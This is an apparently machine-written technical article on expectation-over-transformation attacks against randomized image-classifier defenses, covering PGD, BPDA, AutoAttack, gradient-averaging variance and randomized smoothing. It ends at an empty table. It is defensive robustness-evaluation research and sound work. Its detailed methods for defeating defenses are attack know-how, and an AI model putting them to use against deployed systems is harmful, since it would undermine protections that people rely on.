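# Expectation over transformation: attacking randomized defenses with averaged gradients

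## Randomized defenses, gradient attacks and the idea of averaging

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking machine learning models whose answers depend partly on chance. Some defenders add randomness to an image classifier so that a change that fools it on one run may fail on the next. To get around this, the attacker runs the model many times on the same input, computes for each run which small change to the input would do the most damage, and then changes the input in the average of those directions. Four researchers introduced EOT in 2017 to make printed objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, and within a year attackers were using it against randomized defenses. How reliably EOT tests a defense depends on how many runs the attacker averages, and also on several problems that averaging cannot fix.

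### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, although it still looks ordinary to a person. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda correctly, but classified it as a gibbon after a faint pattern was added. The pattern changed pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the example.

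In their explanation, a model multiplies *n* pixel values by *n* weights of average size *a* and adds up the products. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·*a*·*n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 and, say, *a* = 0.01, the shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same size per pixel typically shifts the sum by only about 0.03, because the positive and negative changes largely cancel. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from choosing the right signs, which an attacker can get from the gradient.

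ε is the attacker's perturbation budget. Under an ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such budgets match real threats poorly, but keep them because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

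The usual attack within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, which in slightly adapted notation is

$$x^{(j+1)}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{(j)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(j)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x*⁽ʲ⁾ the attacked image after *j* steps, *y* the correct label, θ the model's weights, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so each pixel moves by the full step α. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed set 𝒮 around *x*; for an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD-20 repeats this step 20 times.

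Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later found ordinary PGD less dependable than this conjecture suggests, since its fixed step size and its usual loss function can each make a model look stronger than it is. Randomized models are harder still to attack because the gradient at *x*⁽ʲ⁾ describes one draw of the randomness, and the model will make another draw when it classifies the finished image.

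### Where the randomness sits, and what the attacker knows

A defender can randomize the input, for instance by resizing and padding the image before it reaches the network. The defender can also add noise to the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) or to the weights. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) sorts published defenses into these categories, but there are now others. Some defenders keep a set of classifiers and pick one at random for each query. Others use purification, which passes the image through a generative model meant to remove the perturbation, and that model also draws random noise. With language models, the defender can randomly alter the prompt.

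*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes the most effective empirical defenses of its time as randomized, but reports that deterministic versions of the defenses it tested were just as robust.

Whether any of these schemes works depends on what the attacker may know, which a threat model specifies along with the attacker's goal and the changes the attacker may make. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. Carlini and colleagues follow cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only a small key stays secret. They require that the defender can easily replace any secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Under these requirements, a defense may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. It may not rely on one fixed random vector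 added to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker of a randomized defense knows the architecture, the weights, the defense and the distribution of the test-time randomness, but not the values drawn from it. Hiding those values protects the defense less than it may seem, because the attacker can sample from the same distribution as often as needed.

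### A turtle that passes for a rifle

The method for exploiting such draws came out of a different problem. An image that fools a classifier on the screen often stops fooling it once somebody prints it and photographs it at an angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the angle, the lighting and the camera noise into the optimization itself. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the *x*′ near *x* that maximizes log *P*(*y*_adv | *x*′), the log-probability of the wrong class the attacker wants. EOT maximizes the average of that quantity over a distribution *T* of transformations *t*:

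$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big].$$

The second term penalizes visible change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The term measures distance in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly follows human perception. It measures this distance after the transformation because *x* need not be a picture. For a solid object, *x* is the surface texture, and *t* renders the object in some pose. For any one pose, each screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can easily differentiate through the rendering. At each step the researchers averaged over 40 poses. New poses took a lot of computation, so they carried over up to 80% of each batch and drew at least eight afresh.

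They tested on InceptionV3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and chose the target classes at random.

| What they attacked | Test | Classified as the attacker's target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textures for 10 simulated 3D objects | 100 random poses each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle (target: rifle) | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
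| 3D-printed baseball (target: espresso) | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

Without the attack, the classifier correctly identified 70.0% of the transformed photographs, 68.8% of the rendered objects, and the printed turtle and baseball every time. The transformations of the photographs were fairly strong, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by 0.9 to 1.4, shifts in position and brightness, and added noise. The attack's average success rate of 83.4% had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across objects, with a tail of objects on which it did poorly. For the printed objects, the researchers could only guess roughly at the real distribution of light, camera noise and printing errors, but this was evidently good enough for the attack to work.

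The objective does not require *T* to come from the physical world. If a defender resizes every image at random, *T* is the set of possible resizings, and the attacker can sample from their exact distribution, whereas Athalye and colleagues had only an approximation when they made the turtle. In the 2018 conference version, they conclude that defenses which transform the input at random are "not secure". That goes somewhat further than their experiments, because their objective penalized visible change but did not cap the change to each pixel, and they note that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation. In the extreme case, no adversarial example can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, although that transformation would also destroy the classifier's accuracy. A given defense with a given ε therefore still has to be tested with an actual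 attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out several such attacks, each under the budget that the defenders had named.

### The gradient of an average

An attacker who wants to raise the expected loss of a randomized classifier *f*(*t*(*x*)) needs the gradient of an expectation. Nobody can usually compute that expectation exactly, but under mild conditions

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\,L\big(f(t(x)),y\big)=\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)),y\big),$$

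and the right-hand side is something one can sample. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner state the identity for the classifier's output and list no conditions. If *T* has finitely many members with fixed probabilities, and the loss is differentiable at *x* for each of them, it is just the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous *T* it is enough that three things hold:

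- the distribution of *t* does not change with *x*;
- for almost every draw, the loss is differentiable at *x* and has no jumps near it;
- the steepness of the loss around *x* has a bound for each draw, and those bounds have a finite mean.

The kinks in ordinary network layers do no harm, since a random draw almost never lands exactly on one. Real defenses do break the conditions, though. Stochastic activation pruning deletes activations at random with probabilities that depend on their size, and therefore on *x*. Writing *p*ₜ(*x*) for the probability of a draw and *L*ₜ(*x*) for its loss, the product rule gives

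$$\nabla_x\sum_t p_t(x)\,L_t(x)=\sum_t p_t(x)\,\nabla_x L_t(x)+\sum_t L_t(x)\,\nabla_x p_t(x),$$

and averaging ordinary gradients recovers only the first sum. The missing part need not be fatal: ten draws per step gave Athalye, Carlini and Wagner useful gradients against this very defense.

Jumps are worse because averaging the slopes can miss a change in the average score. Suppose a score equals 1 when *x* plus random noise is positive and 0 otherwise. Each draw has slope zero almost everywhere, so the average slope is zero, even though the average score rises smoothly with *x*. Rounding produces such jumps. *MOAT* (2026), a defense for image models, combines random transformations with JPEG compression, which involves rounding. Averaging over more draws will not by itself restore a gradient that the rounding has removed.

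Where the conditions do hold, the attacker draws *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ independently and computes

$$\hat g_m(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big).$$

This estimate replaces the gradient in the PGD update, with new draws at every step. EOT-20 means *m* = 20, and an attack of *k* steps requires *k* × *m* gradient computations. With *m* = 1 it is plain PGD, which can work poorly because the sign function gives faint, noisy derivatives the same weight as clear ones. If a derivative's mean is a tenth of its standard deviation across draws, and the draws are normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign only about 54% of the time. The choice of *m* can change how robust a defense appears. In *DRIFT* (2025), a randomized defense's robust accuracy (the share of images it still classified correctly under attack) fell by about 19 points at the larger budgets when *m* rose from 5 to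 20.

There is also a choice of what to average. The 2017 paper averages log-probabilities, the 2018 paper the classifier's outputs. If *p* is the probability that one draw gives to the correct label, then

$$\nabla\log\mathbb E[p]=\frac{\mathbb E[\,p\,\nabla\log p\,]}{\mathbb E[p]},$$

so an attack on the average output concentrates on the draws that still answer correctly, while an attack on the average log-loss gives every draw's log-gradient equal weight. Papers use the name EOT for both.

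*MOAT* still counts the extra computation EOT requires as part of its protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had rejected that argument eight years earlier, saying that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They are surely right when a white-box attacker has no stated time limit, because the need for averaging hinders the attack only by multiplying its computation by *m*.

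### Gradient masking, BPDA and AutoAttack

A defense masks its gradients when following them fails to produce adversarial examples even though such examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the gradients obfuscated when the design of the defense makes this unavoidable, and stochastic when the cause is randomness, so that a single draw misestimates the true gradient. One warning sign is that a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, does better than a white-box one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) applies this check to a randomized CIFAR-10 model, which kept 76.63% accuracy under a suite of gradient-based attacks with EOT and 81.81% under a black-box attack, and takes the lower accuracy under the gradient-based suite as a sign that the gradients are informative. The check can expose gross masking, but it cannot show that the gradient attack averaged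 enough draws, because a mediocre gradient attack may also beat a black-box one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for operations such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defense forward but substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. For JPEG compression, the identity function works because the output looks much like the input. An attacker can combine BPDA with EOT, but averaging does not remove the error that the substitute introduces.

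Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite needs no tuning by the user. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step size, FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the black-box Square Attack. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. For randomized models, it averages 20 gradients per PGD step and omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. In nine tests of published randomized defenses, Croce and Hein always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, in seven cases by more than ten percentage points.

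Even so, the public rankings leave out randomized models. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) accepts only models with a fully deterministic forward pass. *RobustBench* (2020) has the same rule and reports no known standard evaluation that works reliably outside its restrictions. Figures for randomized defenses therefore come largely from attacks that the defenders or their critics set up themselves. The figures also vary with the scoring rule. Some evaluations measure accuracy on a single draw, while others take a majority vote over several. Others count an attack as successful only if the model fails on all ten draws, or as soon as one resubmission succeeds.

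## Bias, variance and cost of the averaged gradient

An averaged gradient can be off for two reasons. It varies from one batch of draws to the next, and a larger *m* reduces that variation. It can also be off on average, because the attacker averages the wrong quantity or computes each single gradient incorrectly, and then a larger *m* may not help at all. For one pixel, let *g* be the derivative the attacker needs, *b* the average error (the bias) and *s* the standard deviation of the derivative from a single draw. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of *m* draws has variance *m*·*s*², and dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*². Hence

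$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat g_m-g)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

Four times as many draws halve the typical noise and leave *b* where it was.

### What noise does to a sign step

Take *b* = 0 for now. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD keeps only the sign of each derivative. If the draws follow a normal distribution and the mean derivative is *r* times *s*, then the average of *m* draws has mean *r*·*s* and standard deviation *s*/√*m*. Its sign is wrong with probability Φ(−*r*√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a pixel with *r* = 0.1:

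| Draws per step (*m*) | Wrong sign | Net movement per step | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.08 α | 0.10 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.25 α | 0.30 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.35 α | 0.41 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.68 α | 0.71 |

Net movement is the step size α times the difference between the share of right steps and the share of wrong ones. The cosine is √(*mr*²/(1 + *mr*²)) when every pixel in the image has the same ratio *r*. It matters for ℓ2 attacks because they keep the relative sizes of the derivatives.

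To first order, one step raises the loss in proportion to the net movement, so a step based on a single draw gives 8% of the increase that perfect signs would give, and a step based on a hundred draws gives 68%. Averaging a hundred draws therefore yields about nine times the gain for a hundred times the computation, which suggests that averaging may not be the best use of limited computation.

Skewed derivatives are harder to handle than normally distributed ones. Suppose a derivative equals −1 on 90% of draws and +20 on the remaining 10%. Its mean is +1.1, but a single draw has the wrong sign nine times out of ten. A thousand steps that each take the sign of one draw would therefore move the pixel steadily the wrong way, because they follow the majority of draws, whereas EOT requires the mean. An average of ten draws has the right sign 65% of the time, and an average of twenty 88%. Cross-entropy,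 the negative log-probability of the correct class, can produce such skewed derivatives when the model is confidently right on most draws and wrong on a few, because the draws it gets confidently right contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

### Many noisy steps or fewer clean ones

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) measure the strength of an attack by its gradient budget, *k* × *m*, where *k* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of draws averaged at each step. They concede that a white-box attacker has no such limit in practice, but fixing the budget allows a fair comparison between attacks. With a budget of 1,000 gradients, the attacker might take 1,000 steps with one draw each or 100 steps with ten draws each.

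If the gradient stays constant and the projection has no effect, a pixel with an average net movement of *d* per step (in units of α) moves *kd* on average after *k* steps, with a standard deviation of √(*k*(1 − *d*²)). For the pixel with *r* = 0.1, 1,000 steps of one draw each give a mean of 80α and a standard deviation of 31.5α, a drift-to-noise ratio of 2.53. Spending the same 1,000 draws on 100 steps of ten draws each gives 24.8α and 9.7α, a ratio of 2.56. An attack that used the raw derivative instead of its sign would have a ratio of 0.1 × √1000 = 3.16 in both cases.

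The two plans therefore tie only if the attacker adjusts the step size, because the single-draw attack travels about three times as far for the same α. The adjustment matters because of the projection. With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel is at most eight steps from its original value, and clipping discards any progress beyond that. If we model the pixel as a random walk between two walls, the single-draw attack holds it on average at only 43% of the allowed change in the useful direction, while ten draws per step hold it at 81%. If the single-draw attacker cuts α to about a third, the figure rises to 77%, because the pixel now takes about 25 steps to cross the same distance and a run of wrong signs sets it back less.

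Gao and colleagues report the same pattern in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, where PGD without averaging did better with small steps and EOT needed larger ones. One defense they attacked has a discontinuous activation function, so the attacker adds noise to estimate a usable gradient. Small steps without averaging and larger steps with averaging reduced its accuracy at almost the same rate per gradient computed. Another defense rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 steps with one draw each and 10 steps with five draws each both succeeded against it every time in an untargeted attack and 99.0% of the time in a targeted one.

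Curvature can favor either plan, depending on α. If the attacker uses the same α for both, the single-draw path wanders about three times as widely. Where the gradient changes over that distance, the attacker measures it in the wrong places, and averaging before each move works better. If the attacker reduces α so that both paths wander about equally, the single-draw plan works better on a bending path because it measures the gradient at ten times as many points.

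In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, averaging did outperform single draws at an equal budget. The defense added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs, and the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, and 1,000 steps of one draw succeeded on 34.8%. At 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for more steps. They conclude that EOT is worth using only when a defense is random enough. That conclusion is reasonable, but the smallest step they tried, 0.5/255, may still have been too large for single draws at the higher noise level. Lopsided derivatives could also account for some of the gap.

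The running time of an attack with budget *k* × *m* depends on the hardware. If the hardware can process all *m* copies of a batch of images at once, the attack takes about as long as *k* ordinary steps. If one copy of the batch already fills the memory, it takes about as long as *k* × *m* steps. An attacker with enough memory for several copies therefore has a reason to average even when the two plans perform equally well for the same budget.

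### Three quantities to average

The derivative *g* that the attacker needs depends on how the defender turns random outputs into an answer. Let *F*(*t*(*x*)) be the class probabilities from one draw, and *z*(*t*(*x*)) the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into those probabilities. With ℓ for the cross-entropy, the attacker can maximize any of

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{loss}}&=\mathbb E_t\big[\ell(F(t(x)),y)\big] &&\text{(mean of the losses)},\\
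J_{\text{soft}}&=\ell\big(\mathbb E_t[F(t(x))],y\big) &&\text{(loss of the mean softmax)},\\
J_{\text{logit}}&=\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbb E_t[z(t(x))]),y\big) &&\text{(loss of the mean logits)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, showed how much the choice matters for randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier returns the class that its base network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image. If the top class has probability *p*_A under the noise and the runner-up *p*_B, then no ℓ2 change shorter than

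$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, this radius is 0.64.

Earlier researchers had attacked smoothed classifiers using the mean of the losses, with little effect. Salman and colleagues explain that this method searches for an image that fools the base network and keeps fooling it under noise. The smoothed classifier can fail well before that, once the correct class's average probability has fallen enough. They therefore attacked the loss of the mean softmax instead, using the mean softmax as a smooth substitute for the classifier's vote.

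An example with two draws and two classes is enough to show the conflict. The averaged answer is correct when the true class has a mean probability above 0.5.

| True-class probability on the two draws | Mean of the losses | Loss of the mean softmax | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.52, correct |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45, wrong |

An attacker who maximizes the mean of the losses would choose the first image, which the defended model classifies correctly. The second image would be the better choice even against a defender who uses a single draw, because the model never classifies it correctly, whereas it classifies the first correctly half the time. The attacker would choose wrongly because *J*_loss need not rank images as the defense's decision rule does. This can happen even though the average of *m* single-draw gradients is an unbiased estimate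 of the gradient of *J*_loss for every *m*.

Averaging probabilities and averaging logits can also give different answers. If three draws give the true class probabilities of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean probability is 0.47, and a defender who averages probabilities answers incorrectly. The corresponding logit differences are 6.9, −1.4 and −1.4. Their mean is positive, so a defender who averages logits answers correctly. Published defenses use both rules, and others take a majority vote. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines its classifier by the expected logits, while Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, average softmax probabilities.

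Sitawarin and colleagues got stronger results against their averaged-softmax defense by attacking the mean logits than by attacking the mean softmax, which the defense itself uses. Softmax probabilities, unlike logits, hardly respond to small changes when the network is confident. A few draws on which the network is uncertain therefore supply most of the averaged softmax gradient, and the effective number of samples is smaller than *m*. In the same tests, raising *m* from 5 to 20 strengthened the attacks on the mean softmax and the mean logits, but not on the mean of the losses. So an evaluator who sees no improvement from extra draws may be using the wrong objective, rather than already having enough samples.

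### Bias from a finite sample

To attack the mean softmax, Salman and colleagues put a sample average inside the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log\bar p_m\Big),\qquad \bar p_m=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F(x+\delta_i)_y,\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They note that this estimate converges to the right gradient but is biased for any finite *m*, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. If *p* is the true-class probability on one draw, the estimated loss is too high on average by roughly

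$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2m\,(\mathbb E[p])^2}.$$

Suppose each draw in the example above gives 0.99 or 0.05 with equal probability. The estimated loss averages 1.50 at *m* = 1, 1.08 at *m* = 2 and 0.70 at *m* = 10, against a true value of 0.65. The attack is the same as the mean-of-losses attack when *m* = 1 and approaches the intended objective as *m* grows.

This bias matters less than it appears to. For a given set of draws,

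$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p_m)=-\frac{1}{\bar p_m}\,\nabla_x\bar p_m,$$

and ∇*p̄*ₘ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the mean probability. The factor 1/*p̄*ₘ changes the length of the vector but not its direction. A sign step, or an ℓ2 step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length, comes out exactly the same with or without the logarithm. Noise in the direction remains, and that probably explains most of the effect of *m* in practice.

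Salman and colleagues varied *m* from 1 to 128 on CIFAR-10. With one draw, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. It improved as *m* increased, but they saw no noticeable gain beyond 128. Randomized smoothing allows a check on this result because its certificate gives a lower limit on accuracy under any attack, up to a small, controlled chance of sampling error. More draws brought the accuracy under attack closer to that limit. Most other randomized defenses have no such limit, so a plateau might only mean that the attack is stuck.

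A margin loss has a finite-sample bias of another kind. Sitawarin and colleagues use

$$\max_{j\ne y}\bar z_j-\bar z_y,$$

the gap between the highest mean logit among the wrong classes and the mean logit of the correct class. They call its gradient estimates unbiased because the loss is linear. That is true if the attacker fixes the wrong class *j*, but taking a maximum is not a linear operation. Suppose two wrong classes have the same expected logit, and their logits vary independently and normally with standard deviation *s*. The larger of the two sample means exceeds the common value by 0.56·*s*/√*m* on average, or 0.18·*s* at *m* = 10. Near such a tie, the attack pushes towards whichever class happens to lead in the current batch, and successive steps may pull in different directions. The bias fades quickly once one wrong class is clearly ahead.

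The order of operations also matters for attackers who see only outputs. *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes adding noise to the probabilities a model returns, to spoil gradient estimates made from differences between outputs. It reports that averaging over queries reduces the variance only in proportion to the number of queries, and that the attacker's log-ratio loss leaves an error even in expectation. The second point applies to an attacker who takes logarithms before averaging. If the noise has zero mean, averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm shrinks this error roughly as 1/*m*.

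### What convergence theory promises

Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result from stochastic optimization to explain why noisy gradients slow an attack. After *T* steps, the remaining error in the objective is of order

$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt T},$$

where σ_g² bounds the expected squared distance between a gradient estimate and the true gradient. The result assumes a smooth, convex objective (concave, for an attacker who maximizes), this bound on the variance, and a suitable step size. Averaging *m* draws replaces σ_g with σ_g/√*m*. If the attacker has a total budget of *B* gradients, then *T* = *B*/*m*, and the error becomes

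$$\frac mB+\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt B}.$$

The noise term does not depend on how the attacker divides the budget, but the other term grows with *m*. The bound therefore implies that one draw per step is always the best use of a fixed budget, which contradicts the 40.3% against 34.8% that Gao and colleagues measured.

Several of the assumptions fail for a typical attack. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the image, so PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum even with precise gradients. Networks with kinked activation functions are not smooth, although averaging over Gaussian noise makes the expected output smooth. The theorem assumes steps along the gradient, but PGD usually steps along the gradient's sign, and when the gradient estimates have a skewed distribution, their signs can point the wrong way on average. The best step size depends on quantities that the attacker does not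 know. Bounded variance is the safest assumption, at least for ordinary networks and differentiable transformations. The formula therefore gives good reason to think that noise slows an attack, but it is not a reliable way to choose *m*.

### Reducing noise without more gradients

Momentum reuses old gradients by keeping a running total *v* ← μ*v* + *ĝ* and moving along *v*. With μ = 0.9 and a constant true gradient, the weighted average behind *v* has one nineteenth of the variance of a single estimate, as if the attacker had averaged 19 times as many draws. But the gradients in that average are nine steps old on average. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) combined momentum with EOT and outperformed both momentum alone and the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack on two randomized CIFAR-10 defenses. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best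 μ varied between settings, and got better results with an optimizer that averages several momentum terms.

They also tested partly shared randomness. Their defense applies a random selection of transformations in random order. When all ten draws in a step used the same selection and order, and differed only in the remaining random settings, the basic EOT attack reduced accuracy to 51.44% instead of 70.79%. They attribute this to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94, although sharing also added some bias. The drop in variance is larger than it looks because they measure the variance of signs. A sign is always +1 or −1, so its variance is one minus its squared mean, and the typical mean sign rose from about 0.17 to 0.24.

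Their explanation still seems incomplete. Draws that share an order are closer to one another, but not necessarily to the gradient averaged over all orders. If the attacker picks a new order at each step, as their description suggests, the raw estimate is unbiased over the whole attack, but its total variance is higher than with independent draws because the choice of order no longer averages out within a step. The improvement in the attack is large and real, but the formula *s*²/*m* does not predict it.

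An attacker can also keep the same random seeds for the whole attack. The objective is then a deterministic function, the average over *m* fixed draws, which PGD can maximize without gradient noise. But the attack may overfit to those draws and produce an image that fails on new ones. Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise at every attack step when they generate training examples, and say only that this intuitively stabilizes the process. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), whose defense switches at random between paths through a network, includes both an attack that fixes a single path and an EOT attack with ten draws. For diffusion purification, fixing a single seed seems unlikely to work well, because *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that perturbations made under different random configurations had a mean correlation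 of only about 0.08.

Sharing a seed is much safer when the attacker only wants to compare two outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a defense that answers each query with one of two similar functions, *f* or *f̃*, chosen at random. An attacker without gradients queries *x* and a nearby point *x* + *h***u**, then divides the difference in outputs by *h*. If the two queries use different functions, the result contains an extra error of size |*f*(*x*) − *f̃*(*x*)|/*h*. With a gap of 0.01 and *h* = 0.001, that error is 10, and a smaller *h* makes it larger. The error averages to zero, but slowly. It vanishes if both queries use the same function, which a white-box attacker can ensure by fixing the seed but a black-box attacker cannot. *DRIFT* likewise uses common randomness in its evaluation when it compares attacks with different numbers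 of samples.

Another standard way to reduce variance is to pair opposite draws. For Gaussian noise, the attacker averages the gradients at *x* + δ and *x* − δ. If *c* is the correlation between the paired gradients, the variance of an average over *m* gradients is *s*²(1 + *c*)/*m*. Where the gradient changes roughly linearly with the noise, *c* is close to −1 and pairing removes nearly all the variance. If *c* is positive, the variance is higher than with independent draws. The method is also hard to apply to random crops, which have no obvious opposite.

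A control variate is a random quantity with a known mean that the attacker subtracts to cancel noise. An estimator that Salman and colleagues tried shows where it might help. By a result known as Stein's lemma,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_\delta[F(x+\delta)_y]=\mathbb E_\delta\Big[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}F(x+\delta)_y\Big],$$

so the attacker can estimate the gradient from outputs alone, without bias, even when the base network is not differentiable. The attack nevertheless turned out to be weak, and they suspected high variance. A rough calculation supports them. The true gradient of the smoothed probability has length at most 0.8/σ. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and *F* around 0.9, the noise in an average of 128 draws has length of about 4.4/σ, more than five times as much.

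Since δ has mean zero, the attacker can subtract any constant *c*₀ from *F* without changing the expectation. If *F* typically stays within 0.1 of its mean, setting *c*₀ to that mean would cut the noise about ninefold. The comparisons by Sitawarin and colleagues don't include opposite draws or control variates, so the argument for using them against randomized defenses is based on algebra rather than measured attacks.

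### When the backward pass is wrong

None of these methods helps if every gradient contains the same systematic error. If an attacker uses BPDA and the smooth substitute adds a bias *b* to a pixel's derivative, the average converges to *g* + *b*. When *b* has the opposite sign to *g* and is larger in magnitude, more averaging makes the estimated sign more likely to be wrong. With *g* = 0.1·*s* and *b* = −0.15·*s*, the sign is wrong 52% of the time with one draw, 69% with a hundred and 94% with a thousand. Momentum has the same effect because it accumulates the bias along with the signal. A faulty gradient through a diffusion model causes the same problem.

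A small bias can be worth accepting if it removes a lot of noise, because the squared error is *b*² + *s*²/*m*. Halving *s* reduces the noise term as much as using four times as many draws, so an attacker with few draws may benefit even if the bias increases somewhat. As *m* grows, *b*² dominates the error and the added bias is no longer worthwhile. A substitute whose values are close to the original function's can still produce a large *b*, because its slopes may be very different.

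Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much approximate gradients weaken the attack on a defense made up only of differentiable transformations, where they could also compute exact gradients. Both attacks used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and the same loss. The defended model kept 26.06% accuracy against the attack with exact gradients. It kept 65.28% when the backward pass used small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, although each network reproduced its transformation with a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel.

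## Random resizing and other input transformations

An attacker can compute exact gradients through resizing an image and padding it with zeros, so attacking a defense that only does these two things at random tests gradient averaging on its own. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a defense at ICLR 2018. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), presented at the same conference, proposed several transformations, some of them both random and hard to differentiate. Both defenses looked strong in their original tests, but attacks that averaged gradients over fresh random draws defeated them.

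### Resizing and padding

The resizing defense takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and picks a new size *r* between 299 and 330 at random. It resizes the image to *r* by *r* and puts it at a random position on a canvas of 331 by 331 zeros. The image can sit in 332 − *r* places along each direction, so the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=12{,}528.$$

The network needs no retraining. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four test networks classified correctly, the random layers lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

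Xie and colleagues used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full ε. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) take many steps to look for a change just large enough to cross the decision boundary. The attacker either ignored the defense, prepared for one fixed pattern with the image in the center, or prepared for 21 fixed patterns that combined several sizes with the corners and the center. Each cell below gives Inception-v3's accuracy on the model the attacker prepared for, followed by its accuracy when the defense chose its pattern at random.

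| Attack | Defense ignored | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
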